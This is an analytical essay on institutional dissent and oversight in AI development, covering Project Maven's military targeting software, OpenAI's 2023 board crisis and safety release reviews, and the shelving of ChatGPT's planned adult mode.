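By 2020 the Army's 18th Airborne Corps was testing whether the Maven Smart System could help choose targets. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the corps sent people to Europe to help the Ukrainians. Maven performed badly at first. Its algorithms had been trained on footage of the Middle East and could not recognize tanks in snow. Detection scores fell to between 10 and 30 percent. The system also often froze for eight seconds because data crossed the Atlantic as many as four times.

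The team collected satellite images of the Russian column approaching Kyiv and woke contractors at 2 a.m. to retrain the software, whose scores then began to recover. By May the corps was regularly sending the Ukrainians locations for possible strikes, sometimes 70 in a day and once 267. It called them "points of interest" rather than targets to avoid implying that the United States had joined the war. Some of the Americans involved thought they were going too far and others thought Ukraine needed everything they had, but the public did not hear about this disagreement.

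Success in Ukraine brought Maven many more users, but a senior commander who used it gave it a C-plus in 2023, Manson told Mosley (2026) in *America's first AI-fueled war is unfolding right now in Iran*. In February 2024 US forces used Maven to help select some of 85 targets in Iraq and Syria.

### Whitworth's change of mind

Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, a career intelligence officer, was the skeptic with the most power over Maven. According to Manson's book, he questioned whether Maven skipped steps in the targeting process and who would be accountable when something went wrong. Before a planned strike, officers normally research the target, ask other analysts to check the intelligence and confirm that an attack would be lawful. Each step takes time but can catch a mistake, such as an outdated address. Software might speed up these steps or lead people to skip some, and an outsider who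 sees only that strikes are faster cannot tell which.

Whitworth became director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyzes satellite and aerial images, on June 3, 2022, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Transforming Terrain*. The Pentagon was then dividing Maven between NGA and a new AI office, so he gained the power to end a program he had doubted. He closely resembled Royer's "exit champion" because he was a respected insider with no earlier decision to defend.

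He kept it and was soon praising it. In May 2023, a few months after NGA took over its part of Maven, he said Maven had already contributed to some of the country's most important operations (DefenseScoop, *NGA working with combatant commands to integrate Maven AI capabilities into workflows*, 2023). In late 2024 he announced that NGA's part was a "program of record", with a lasting place in the budget, and that combat commanders were using it, ExecutiveGov (2024) reported. NGA's own account of that event lists "targeting", a word Maven's founders had once avoided, among the uses of AI he discussed. According to Breaking Defense (2025), Maven had 20,000 active users by May 2025, and in one exercise a targeting team had cut the time from detecting a target to attacking it from hours to minutes.

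Perhaps Whitworth changed his mind because Project Maven had addressed his objections. The software had improved, and the retraining for Ukraine showed that the team could fix a serious failure quickly. Commanders still made the final decision to strike. The system also labels each piece of data, so an investigator can in principle trace where a target came from. As director, Whitworth could examine secret evidence unavailable to outside critics.

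Another possibility is that Maven's success led him to set aside his objections even though they had not been resolved. Once NGA owned part of Maven, the program's users and funding made the agency more important, and the agency's director no longer had the independence from the program that the *Columbia* investigators wanted NASA's safety engineers to have. His public arguments were about speed, popularity and use in combat, none of which shows that officers were still taking every step.

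Manson's reporting from 2023 and 2024 gives some reason to worry about that. The people building the system identified six points where a person took part in the decision process. Software was replacing the person at three of them and making the person a supervisor at a fourth. An officer described approving the algorithm's suggestions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept."

The first explanation has good support on software quality but little on accountability, though a speech at an industry conference is unlikely to reveal secret safeguards. Better evidence would be how often officers reject Maven's suggestions, how long they spend on each one and how often the approved targets turn out to be wrong. The Pentagon has not published those figures, and Hegseth has cut the independent test office that might have collected them.

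### Lives saved and lives lost

Maven's supporters argue that caution also gets people killed. In August 2021, during the withdrawal from Kabul, a US drone strike killed 10 civilians, including seven children. The strike did not involve Maven. One member of the Maven team later wrote on LinkedIn that the victims would have lived if nobody had delayed the effort to apply AI to drone video, and he blamed Google's resistance.

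This is possible but hard to believe as stated. Google's algorithms stayed in use after the protest, and other companies were already supplying more. The main error in Kabul was that analysts, who had followed an aid worker's white car for hours, had convinced themselves that he was a terrorist. Software that labels a car as a car would not have corrected them. It might have helped at the end, because an Air Force review found that a child was visible on the video two minutes before the strike. Nobody can say whether an algorithm from 2021 would have noticed the child, or whether anyone would have acted in time.

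Another team member told Manson that "the machine can't be worse than a human". The team could not know that without a measured human error rate, and in the Philippines and Ukraine the machine was at first very bad. A Google engineer who had opposed the contract complained that people always say AI will save lives but don't specify how. AI could do so in some specific ways, such as by spotting a civilian whom a tired analyst has missed. These affect the risk of each strike, but Maven also changes how many strikes a military can carry out.

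An NGA official told Manson that computer vision had raised the number of targets the United States could hit in a day from under 100 to 1,000, and that language models had since raised it to 5,000. If better software cut the share of strikes that hit the wrong target from 2 percent to 1 percent, but strikes rose from 100 to 1,000 a day, the number of such mistakes would rise from 2 to 10 a day. A faster campaign could still save lives overall if it ended the war sooner, but that depends more on strategy than on targeting.

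More targets per day also means less time to check each one. If 50 teams work around the clock, each team has 72 minutes per target at 1,000 targets a day, and about 14 minutes at 5,000. The Pentagon would need many more people to check targets as carefully as before, unless software does part of the checking.

US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war against Iran in 2026, and more than 12,000 by early April. Manson reports that the forces relied on the Maven Smart System and that Claude sped up the work around each decision. On the first day, an American Tomahawk missile hit a girls' elementary school in southern Iran and killed more than 165 people, most of them schoolgirls. A preliminary military investigation found that outdated intelligence was the likely cause. In late March, the Pentagon was still investigating whether Maven had played any part.

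Cukor has become more cautious. He told Manson that the technology had "dark parts" and that the military should know its flaws while using it. Some of his allies say AI will make war easier to audit because every piece of data leaves a trail, and the school strike could test that claim. If the building was on an old target list, no detection algorithm caused the error. Investigators would then need to find out whether any person or software had checked the list against a current map before the launch, and who was responsible for making sure that happened.

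## OpenAI's board crisis and its release reviews, 2022–2024

Whitworth became less independent of Maven once his own agency ran part of it. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had tried to prevent that kind of conflict by placing its business under a nonprofit board whose independent directors held no shares in it. A separate internal body reviewed new models before release. Both checks failed under pressure. Microsoft tested GPT-4 on users in India before the reviewers had evaluated it, and the directors fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 but took him back five days later.

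Much of the detailed evidence comes from a lawsuit Elon Musk filed in 2024, accusing Altman and others of turning a charity into a business to enrich themselves. Musk had helped found OpenAI in 2015 and left its board in 2018. At the trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026, former executives and directors testified under oath, but few were neutral. Musk owns a rival AI company, xAI. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, and Ilya Sutskever, its former chief scientist, have both founded AI companies since leaving. Altman was defending his job, because Musk wanted the court to remove him.

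### Two checks on paper

OpenAI's founders set up a nonprofit to benefit everyone by building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most mental work. By 2017 they had concluded they needed far more computing power. "If there is no funding, there is no big computer," Sutskever testified, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. In 2019 the nonprofit created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money. Microsoft invested $13 billion over three rounds.

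The first check was the nonprofit's board, which controlled the subsidiary and could dismiss its chief executive. In May 2023, Altman told senators in *Testimony of Sam Altman before the US Senate* that Microsoft had no board seat and did not control OpenAI. Formally, this governance arrangement was stronger than NASA's before the *Columbia* accident.

But Microsoft had gained influence in other ways. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that the contracts let Microsoft sell products based on OpenAI's technology, place 20 of its employees inside OpenAI and take part in "major decisions" affecting the business, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026). The directors also depended on Altman for information. Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who joined the board in 2018, had believed that the structure could resist investor pressure, but according to Piedmont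 Exedra's summary of her testimony, it worked only if management kept the board informed.

The second check was the deployment safety board, which OpenAI shared with Microsoft. Staff were supposed to submit new models to this board for evaluation before giving users access. The safety board could catch a dangerous model only if staff submitted it and waited for the answer. The nonprofit's directors would learn of a skipped review only if an executive or employee told them.

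Helen Toner, a policy researcher on OpenAI's board, learned about the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 from screenshots on Twitter. She testified that this did not surprise her, because she was used to the board not knowing much (Robertson and Lopatto, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, 2026). Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, said that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026). Zilis now works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, but Toner's account supports hers. In Altman's defense, ChatGPT added a chat window to a type of model that software developers could already use, and few people at OpenAI expected it to become famous.

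### The test in India and the disputed exemption

Microsoft tested a version of GPT-4 through its Bing search engine in India before the deployment safety board had evaluated the model. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, said at the trial that the model posed no great risk but that OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful", according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. An earlier report, covered in Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception*, alleged that Altman had not disclosed the test. OpenAI's lawyer disputed the allegations.

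There is a respectable case for testing products on the public early. Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, said in February 2023 that "you can't build the perfect product in a lab". *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes him critically and argues that companies should keep products in the lab until they are safe. But a trial in one country is a fairly cautious way to find faults that a lab would miss, and a review board might well have approved it.

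Campbell's argument applies even if the test was safe. A skipped review that does no harm can still lead to what Vaughan called the normalization of deviance, because the next person in a hurry can cite it as a precedent.

The second episode concerned whether a new model needed safety review. Murati testified that Altman told her OpenAI's legal department had exempted the model from the deployment safety board. When a lawyer asked whether he had been telling the truth, she answered "No", according to *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026). She had checked with Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI executive and formerly its top lawyer, and his account did not match Altman's. AI Directory adds that she put the model through the safety board anyway.

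Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, told a harsher version, in which Altman released a model called GPT-4 Turbo without any safety review. He put this to David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour as an expert on nonprofits. Schizer replied that no board could accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. But his job was to assume Molo's facts were true. If the two accounts concern the same model, as seems likely, they conflict on the most important point, because Murati said the model did get its review, and she was in a much better position to know.

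That outcome depended on Murati's suspicion and on her standing to question the chief executive. A junior manager who heard the same thing from Altman might have gone ahead. A rule like SUBSAFE's, which stops managers from waiving requirements on their own, would have required a written exemption from the lawyers, with a copy to the safety board. Murati would then not have needed to investigate what Altman had told her.

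### The case against Altman

Sutskever had thought about removing Altman for at least a year before the board acted, and had discussed it with Murati. He assembled a 52-page document at the directors' request, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). In it he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying," of setting executives against one another, and of creating an environment that was bad for developing safe AGI.

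Toner testified that the process began when Sutskever came to her with his concerns. She described a pattern of behavior, with no single cause, that involved Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). McCauley spoke of repeated crises and said the directors had "real doubts" that they could trust what Altman told them. She had also heard that others at the company were copying his dishonesty.

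Altman rejected this picture at the trial and called himself honest and trustworthy. He also had a strong record as a champion, having helped turn a small laboratory into the leading AI company. Even Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder who wrote in 2024 of Altman's "shortcomings and mistakes", credited him with creating "an incredible organization". The directors had no candidate of similar standing to replace him.

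### Five days in November

The board had six members: Altman, his fellow co-founder Greg Brockman, Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and the technology executive Adam D'Angelo. The last four voted unanimously to fire Altman. Events then moved quickly:

- On Friday, November 17, the board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it, which had hindered its work. OpenAI named Murati interim chief executive. Brockman quit the same day, and so did three researchers, among them Aleksander Madry, who led a team that evaluated risks from AI, according to SiliconANGLE (2023).
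- Over the weekend, Murati pressed the directors for a fuller justification and worked to bring Altman back. The directors talked to Anthropic, a rival company that former OpenAI staff had founded, about a merger in which Anthropic would take over the leadership. They then replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch.
- On Monday, Microsoft said it would hire Altman and Brockman and was ready to take other OpenAI employees too. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese report of a Bloomberg story. Sutskever was among those who signed.
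- By Wednesday, November 22, the directors had agreed to bring Altman back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board.

Sutskever told the court he had changed sides because he feared the turmoil would destroy OpenAI, and called his reversal "a Hail Mary". He did not withdraw his criticism of Altman. WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* presented his testimony as a defense of both the firing and the company.

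### Why the power to dismiss him was not enough

The directors had the legal authority to fire Altman and used it correctly, and no court or regulator overruled them. But they could not make 770 employees work for his successor, and they had not tried to win them over.

The directors publicly complained about Altman's candor but gave no examples. Sutskever had compiled 52 pages of evidence, which almost nobody outside the board had seen. Employees, customers and investors had to weigh the vague complaint against the sudden loss of a leader most of them admired. Nadella, whose company had invested $13 billion, had no warning. He testified that he could not get clear answers from the directors even afterward and concluded that he was dealing with "amateur city". Altman and Brockman were reportedly phoning employees to describe "an evil coup".

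The directors may have had decent reasons for secrecy. If they had warned Altman, he could have rallied support before the vote. Publishing the evidence might have exposed executives who had complained about him in confidence and still worked at the company. An organization that wants people to report on a powerful leader usually has to protect their names, but a board that acts on their reports needs evidence it can show to others. The directors could have asked an outside law firm to investigate before the vote, which would have given them findings to cite without naming anyone. The new board hired such a firm only after Altman had returned.

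The directors also lacked the open support of the one executive who could have held the company together. Dupré (2026) reported in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* that Murati testified that Altman had undermined her and created "chaos", and that she answered "Not always" when a lawyer asked whether he had been honest with her by the fall of 2023. The directors told her about the firing 12 hours before they announced it. Yet she had wanted Altman to stay and quickly began working for his return. Toner said in a deposition that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind was blowing without realizing that she was the wind. Field (2026) observed in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* that the documents Murati produced mostly confused her story. Murati's explanation is that OpenAI would probably have fallen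 apart without Altman, which was a reasonable fear when more than 90 percent of the staff were threatening to leave.

Hirschman expected the threat of exit to make managers listen to their critics. At OpenAI, Altman's supporters made the threat, and it worked against his critics. Microsoft, which already had a license to OpenAI's technology and the computers to run it, made the threat credible by offering everyone at OpenAI a job. In the terms used for military innovators, Microsoft was Altman's sponsor, and it could keep supporting him outside the organization that had dismissed him. Nadella had a business reason to support him. He testified that he wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or joining Google or xAI.

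The number of signatures on the letter is weaker evidence of employees' opinion of Altman than it seems. Campbell, who later testified for Musk's side, signed because she feared that without Altman her colleagues would end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. Once several hundred people had signed, even an employee who thought the board was right had a reason to sign, because OpenAI could not pursue any mission without its researchers.

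Money was another reason to sign the letter. Investors were then preparing to buy shares from employees at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the firing put the sale in doubt. No one can say how many people signed for that reason. Sutskever told the court that his stake was worth about $7 billion by May 2026. He presumably had a large stake in 2023 as well, and he voted to fire Altman anyway, so equity did not determine everyone's choices. But a signature doesn't show whether an employee wanted to save the company or their shares, and a board that relies on employees' support has to expect both motives.

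The aftermath made another dismissal less likely. Jurors saw text messages in which Nadella and Altman discussed new members for the board that would supervise Altman. A company's largest investor normally takes an interest in such appointments, but Altman had told the Senate that Microsoft did not control OpenAI. Campbell worried that the new directors had less experience with safety than those they replaced.

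### How far the dispute was about safety

The board crisis only partly counts as safety dissent. Murati described her criticism of Altman as "completely management related". The law firm WilmerHale investigated the crisis for the new board, and OpenAI published a summary of its findings in March 2024. According to the summary, WilmerHale found that a breakdown in trust caused Altman's firing, not concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It also found that the former directors had expected the firing to ease management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilize the company.

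OpenAI did not publish the full report, and the board that received it had an interest in defending Altman's return. Still, WilmerHale accepted that the directors had described their reasons accurately and had "broad discretion" to fire him, though his conduct "did not mandate removal", as quoted in Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024). Toner's testimony fits the review fairly well, since she spoke of honesty and oversight and did not say that a dangerous product had led to the vote.

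But Sutskever's document does mention safe AGI, and honesty is hard to separate from safety at a company like OpenAI. If the directors cannot trust the chief executive when he says that the lawyers have exempted a model, they have no way to know whether the release review is working. They did have milder options than firing Altman. They could have demanded that every decision of the deployment safety board, including every exemption, come straight to them, much as Rickover had insisted on his carbon copies. They would then have learned about the India test from a document, and a later dispute with Altman would have started from a written record.

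On May 18, 2026, after about two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the claims (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The jury therefore never ruled on the merits. Even a full verdict would have concerned the use of a charity's assets, not whether Altman had misled Murati or whether OpenAI's reviews were adequate. Under cross-examination, Campbell agreed that OpenAI probably handled safety better than Musk's xAI.

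### Nine days to test GPT-4o

OpenAI scheduled the launch of its new model, GPT-4o, for May 13, 2024, six months after Altman's return and the day before Google's annual developer conference. *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model* (Kahn, Goldman and Hays, 2024) describes what followed, drawing on accounts from unnamed current and former employees.

The safety teams had nine days for their tests and worked more than 20 hours a day. They pleaded with Murati for more time. She had sometimes delayed earlier models at their request, despite protests from the commercial teams, but this time she said the date could not move. The tests were not quite finished at launch, though the preliminary finding was that the model was safe.

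Later, according to one of the sources, a safety researcher found that GPT-4o might have exceeded OpenAI's limit for persuasion, the ability to change people's minds or get them to do something. OpenAI had rated this risk "medium" and had promised not to release any model rated "high". OpenAI replied that the later tests had a methodological flaw, that it had followed a deliberate process and that hundreds of millions of people had since used the model safely.

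OpenAI may be right about the flaw, but outsiders cannot check without the test results. Its point about safe use is weaker, because if a chatbot made many people slightly more likely to believe something false, most users would not notice and there would be no accident to investigate. Either way, the dispute came after the launch because the schedule left no time for it earlier. The safety teams raised their objection through the proper channel, with a person who had granted such requests before. It failed because OpenAI gave more weight that week to a competitor's schedule, much as the space station's schedule had influenced NASA's managers in 2003.

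### Leike's resignation and the end of Superalignment

OpenAI had created its Superalignment team in July 2023 to find ways to control AI far more capable than people. Sutskever led the team with Jan Leike, another senior researcher, and OpenAI publicly promised them a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Sutskever told the court that the team was doing "the most important work for the long term".

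Both leaders resigned within days of the GPT-4o launch. Sutskever, who had not returned to work since the crisis, wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about priorities for some time (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He also complained that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members into other research groups.

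Leike's account is one side of a budget dispute, and research leaders generally want more computing power. OpenAI could also argue that safety research does more good when it is done close to the people building the models. But Leike had objected inside the company before he left, and he could measure its commitment against the specific share of computing power it had promised. A safety team that has to ask the product side for computing power is in a similar position to NASA's safety engineers, whose funding came from the programs they checked.

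He was one of many who left. Kahn and colleagues report that almost half of OpenAI's safety researchers resigned in roughly six months. At the end of the year OpenAI also closed its AGI Readiness team, where Campbell studied the risks of AGI, and about half of the team, including Campbell, left the company. Meanwhile OpenAI had grown from fewer than 800 employees to almost 1,800, with many new hires in sales and product management. Some who stayed told the reporters they hoped for fewer arguments now that colleagues they considered overly worried about safety were leaving. Hirschman found the same pattern among the Nigerian railway's customers. The departures were not a complete loss for safety, though, because Leike continued the same kind of research at Anthropic.

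The departures also drew attention to exit agreements that discouraged former employees from criticizing OpenAI. In June, current and former staff of several AI companies published an open letter asking for a right to warn the public.

### The new safety committee

On May 28, 2024, OpenAI announced a Safety and Security Committee of its board. The committee had 90 days to review the company's safeguards and report to the full board, according to Fortune (2024). Altman was one of its first members, so he was helping to review his own decisions. In September he left, and OpenAI turned it into a standing oversight committee with the power to delay a release. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. He sits on the nonprofit's board but not on the for-profit company's, which otherwise has the same members.

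Unlike the old board, the committee has a way to hold back one model without firing anybody. If it delayed a launch by a month, few employees would threaten to resign and Microsoft would have no reason to hire the chief executive. The committee still depends on the company for most of its information.

The launch of the o1 model that September is an early example of how the committee judged a disputed release. Kahn and colleagues reported that many of the teams under Murati thought o1 was not ready, and that some employees considered it unsafe. Altman pushed for a quick release, largely to impress investors in a funding round that would value OpenAI at $150 billion, and the objectors lost. Work to make the model's answers safer and more helpful, which normally comes before a launch, continued after it. When the reporters asked about this, OpenAI sent a statement in which Kolter and another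 committee member, the retired general Paul Nakasone, said the company had tested the model rigorously and released it safely.

Kolter and Nakasone had access to test results that the reporters did not have, and their judgment may have been sound. Their statement did not address whether the committee had heard from the employees who objected, or what it had told those employees.

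## ChatGPT's shelved "adult mode"

Employees who thought o1 was not ready could not delay it, but OpenAI shelved adult mode after advisers, employees and investors objected. This planned setting would let verified adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. Altman announced it in October 2025 for release that December, and in March 2026 OpenAI put it on hold with no new date. It is hard to tell how much the objectors achieved, because engineers were also struggling to build the feature, families were suing OpenAI over users' deaths, and executives wanted to drop side projects.

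Most of the inside detail comes from the Wall Street Journal and the Financial Times, which relied heavily on unnamed sources. Other outlets mostly repeated this reporting, so agreement among them is not independent confirmation.

### The original ban

In the spring of 2021, OpenAI's product safety team, then led by Steven Adler, discovered that a customer's text adventure game running on OpenAI's models was producing sexual stories, some of them about children or violent abductions. Adler describes the episode in *Moral hazard*, DT Next's reprint of his New York Times essay. Sometimes the player steered the story that way and sometimes the AI did. One analysis classified more than 30 percent of players' conversations as explicitly lewd.

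After months of debate, OpenAI banned erotic uses of its models. Adler says his team was worried about how intensely some users became attached to chatbots, especially users with mental health problems, rather than about erotica itself. The team had no tools for managing these attachments.

OpenAI never treated the ban as permanent. In guidelines for its models published in May 2024, it said it was exploring whether it could responsibly allow such content "in age-appropriate contexts". According to Michigan Public (2024), Joanne Jang, who helped write the guidelines, told NPR that OpenAI wanted to start a conversation about erotic text and nude images, but she ruled out deepfakes.

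### Altman's announcement

On October 14, 2025, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had made ChatGPT very restrictive to protect people with mental health problems, which made it less useful and enjoyable for many others. He said the company had "mitigated" the problem, could safely relax most restrictions, and would allow erotica for verified adults in December. According to the Journal's reporting, summarized in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, he had not told his employees about the post beforehand. Hours before the post, OpenAI had introduced a council of outside experts to advise it on users' well-being.

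Altman wrote the next day that he had meant erotica as only one example of giving adults more freedom. He added that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" and compared its plan to the way society treats R-rated films, as Fortune (2025) reported. His position is reasonable, because erotic fiction is legal for adults and a company that forbids it to hundreds of millions of people is making a moral choice for them. Those who want it can also go to smaller chatbot companies that attract less scrutiny. Altman also had a commercial motive, since the Journal reported that he expected erotica to help growth and revenue.

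Adler wanted proof from OpenAI that it had reduced the mental health risks, not a permanent ban. That month the company had published figures on signs of suicidal thinking and psychosis among its users, but without earlier figures for comparison, so outsiders could not tell whether anything had improved.

Altman made it harder for his staff to object by announcing the feature before settling such questions. Anyone who thought adult mode was unsafe then had to argue for breaking a public promise. The *Challenger* engineers had faced a similar disadvantage when NASA's managers required them to show that the rocket would fail.

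### The council

The Expert Council on Well-Being and AI started with eight members, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *OpenAI forms AI, well-being council*. They included psychologists, a former pediatrician and researchers who study how young people use technology. OpenAI had already consulted many of them informally, for example about how to tell parents that a teenager might be in distress. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) described their role as advising and asking questions, and added, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make".

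When OpenAI briefed the council on adult mode in January 2026, all eight members reportedly opposed it. They argued that erotic chats could make people emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find a way to access them. One member, thinking of users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with the chatbot, warned that OpenAI could create a "sexy suicide coach". But the company had already told the council that it intended to go ahead despite the members' concerns.

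The *Columbia* investigators wanted NASA's safety engineers to have both independence and authority. The council was fairly independent, because its members worked at hospitals, universities and nonprofits and did not depend on Altman for promotion. But it had no authority and could only advise managers who had already decided what to do. The board committee that Zico Kolter chairs, by contrast, can delay a release.

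A later version of OpenAI's announcement lists six members. None are from Stanford or Oxford, which were both represented at the start. The announcement gives no reason for the change, which may be unrelated to adult mode.

### Beiermeister's dismissal

Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice president of product policy, had also spoken out against adult mode. OpenAI fired her in early January 2026, after she had taken a leave of absence, and told her the reason was sex discrimination against a male colleague. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague* reports both sides' statements to the Journal. Beiermeister called the allegation "absolutely false". OpenAI praised her work and denied that her departure was related to concerns she had raised there.

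Neither statement describes the alleged conduct. According to TechSpot, the colleague himself had accused her, and she had earlier created a mentoring group for women at OpenAI. No public evidence shows whether the group was related to the complaint.

A dismissal that follows an objection could be retaliation, or it could result from an ordinary complaint against someone who happened to be a critic. A company has to investigate discrimination complaints against everyone, including people who have raised safety concerns, but a complaint may be false, or a company may use a minor one as a pretext. To judge this case, an outsider would need to know when the colleague complained, what investigators found and how OpenAI had treated other executives who faced similar accusations.

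Most of Beiermeister's colleagues presumably knew little more than the public did. Even a fully justified dismissal could have made other critics among them more cautious if they took their cue from senior leaders, as Detert and Trevino's interviewees did.

### The 12 percent figure

OpenAI planned to rely on software that estimates a user's age from how they use ChatGPT. It began introducing the software in January 2026. According to a news report on LexisNexis, users the software classifies as minors get a more restricted version of ChatGPT, and adults misclassified as minors can regain full access by sending a selfie to an identity-checking company.

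The Journal reported that at one point the software had taken about 12 percent of minors for adults. Roughly 100 million people under 18 were using ChatGPT each week, so the same error rate across all of them would give:

100 million × 0.12 = 12 million minors classified as adults

This is an estimate of how many minors the software would have failed to block, not how many would have had erotic chats, since many would never have tried. It also counts a user one month short of 18 the same as a 13-year-old, and errors may be more common among older minors. It leaves out minors who use a parent's account, which would make the problem worse.

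The number of minors who could have gained access also depends on whether there was a second age check. Business Today (2026) reported that users would probably have had to verify that they were over 18, while The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) described a system based on age prediction instead of firm identity checks. If a separate check had caught nine out of ten misclassified minors, 1.2 million would still have gotten through.

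The error rate may also have changed. By late March, the Financial Times put it at over 10 percent. The Next Web took this to mean that the software misjudged one in ten users of any age. That is a different measure, because it would include wrongly restricted adults.

Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* reported that OpenAI told the Journal its software met industry standards and that no such system would ever be foolproof. That is true, but ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, including about 100 million minors, so even a 1 percent error rate would let through a million minors. OpenAI could reduce that number by treating more doubtful cases as minors, but it would then misjudge more adults. If a stricter setting misjudged an extra 5 percent of the roughly 700 million adults, 35 million of them would have to send a selfie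 or accept the restricted version.

The 12 percent figure supports the council's warning that minors would get in, because age prediction alone would have missed millions of them, and another safeguard would have had to stop them. The figure does not measure how much harm adult mode would have done.

### From delay to shelving

Adult mode missed its first launch date before the council's January briefing. In December 2025, Altman declared a "code red" in an internal memo and told teams to focus on improving ChatGPT's core, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI Pushes Back 'Adult Mode' Rollout*. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, then said she expected adult mode in the first quarter of 2026.

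Work continued on a limited version that would produce erotic text but no images, audio or video. Employees reportedly warned that users might use it compulsively, seek more and more extreme content or neglect real relationships. Engineers had trained earlier models to avoid sexual content. When they added sexual material to the training data, the new model also produced scenes of incest and bestiality that were hard to filter out.

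In early March OpenAI postponed the launch again. According to Engadget's *OpenAI is reportedly pushing back the launch of its 'adult mode'*, a spokesperson said the company wanted to work on things that were "a higher priority for more users right now", such as intelligence and personality. OpenAI still intended to release the feature. Futurism took the Journal's report later that month to mean that the launch was about a month away.

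On March 26 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved adult mode indefinitely. The company confirmed the feature was "on hold" and said it would first do long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment. Some people inside OpenAI had discussed scrapping the feature altogether, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*.

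### How much dissent achieved

OpenAI was still preparing to launch adult mode about two months after the council unanimously objected, so the council did not stop it by itself. The December delay is even harder to credit to the council, which had not yet been briefed.

Investors had more power. Two people told the Financial Times that some investors questioned why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside". The Next Web suggests this objection may have been decisive. OpenAI was considering a stock market listing as early as the end of 2026. It faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths, and had told investors that same week that the suits were among the top risks to its business. The Federal Trade Commission was investigating how chatbots affect children, and sexual images made with Grok, the chatbot from Musk's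 xAI, had recently caused an international scandal.

OpenAI was also dropping other consumer products. In the same week it closed Sora, its video generator, which used a lot of computing power relative to its revenue. Executives wanted to concentrate on coding tools and a "super app" built around ChatGPT, so they might have cut adult mode even if nobody had called it dangerous.

Still, there is some direct evidence that internal objections mattered. According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged that internal concerns and technical problems had contributed to the early March delay. Three weeks later, it promised research on emotional attachment, which the council had warned about in January. OpenAI may have cited this research because it sounded better than a weak business case, but it did promise to study the question the objectors had raised.

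The causes also overlap. Investors worried about OpenAI's reputation partly because of the dangers that advisers and employees had described. The filtering problem delayed the launch because people at OpenAI would not release a model that wrote illegal scenes. Dissent therefore probably helped stop adult mode, but so did a difficult engineering problem and a poor commercial case. If the feature had been easy to build and very profitable, the same objections might well have failed, as objections to o1 did.

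The objectors to adult mode prevailed, but one of them, a former senior employee, told the Financial Times that the issue had contributed to their decision to leave. They said of AI's users, "you should have human connections".

Altman also deserves some credit for the outcome. He had made his promise publicly, which made him especially prone to the escalation of commitment that Staw described. OpenAI shelved the feature anyway, though putting it "on hold" spared him from saying that the announcement had been a mistake. The objectors may also have been too pessimistic. Nobody has shown that an erotic chatbot with good safeguards would harm most adults, and the long-term research that could settle the question was still only planned.

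### Since March 2026

Adult mode had not returned by early September 2026. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that it had no launch date and that ChatGPT still restricted erotic requests.

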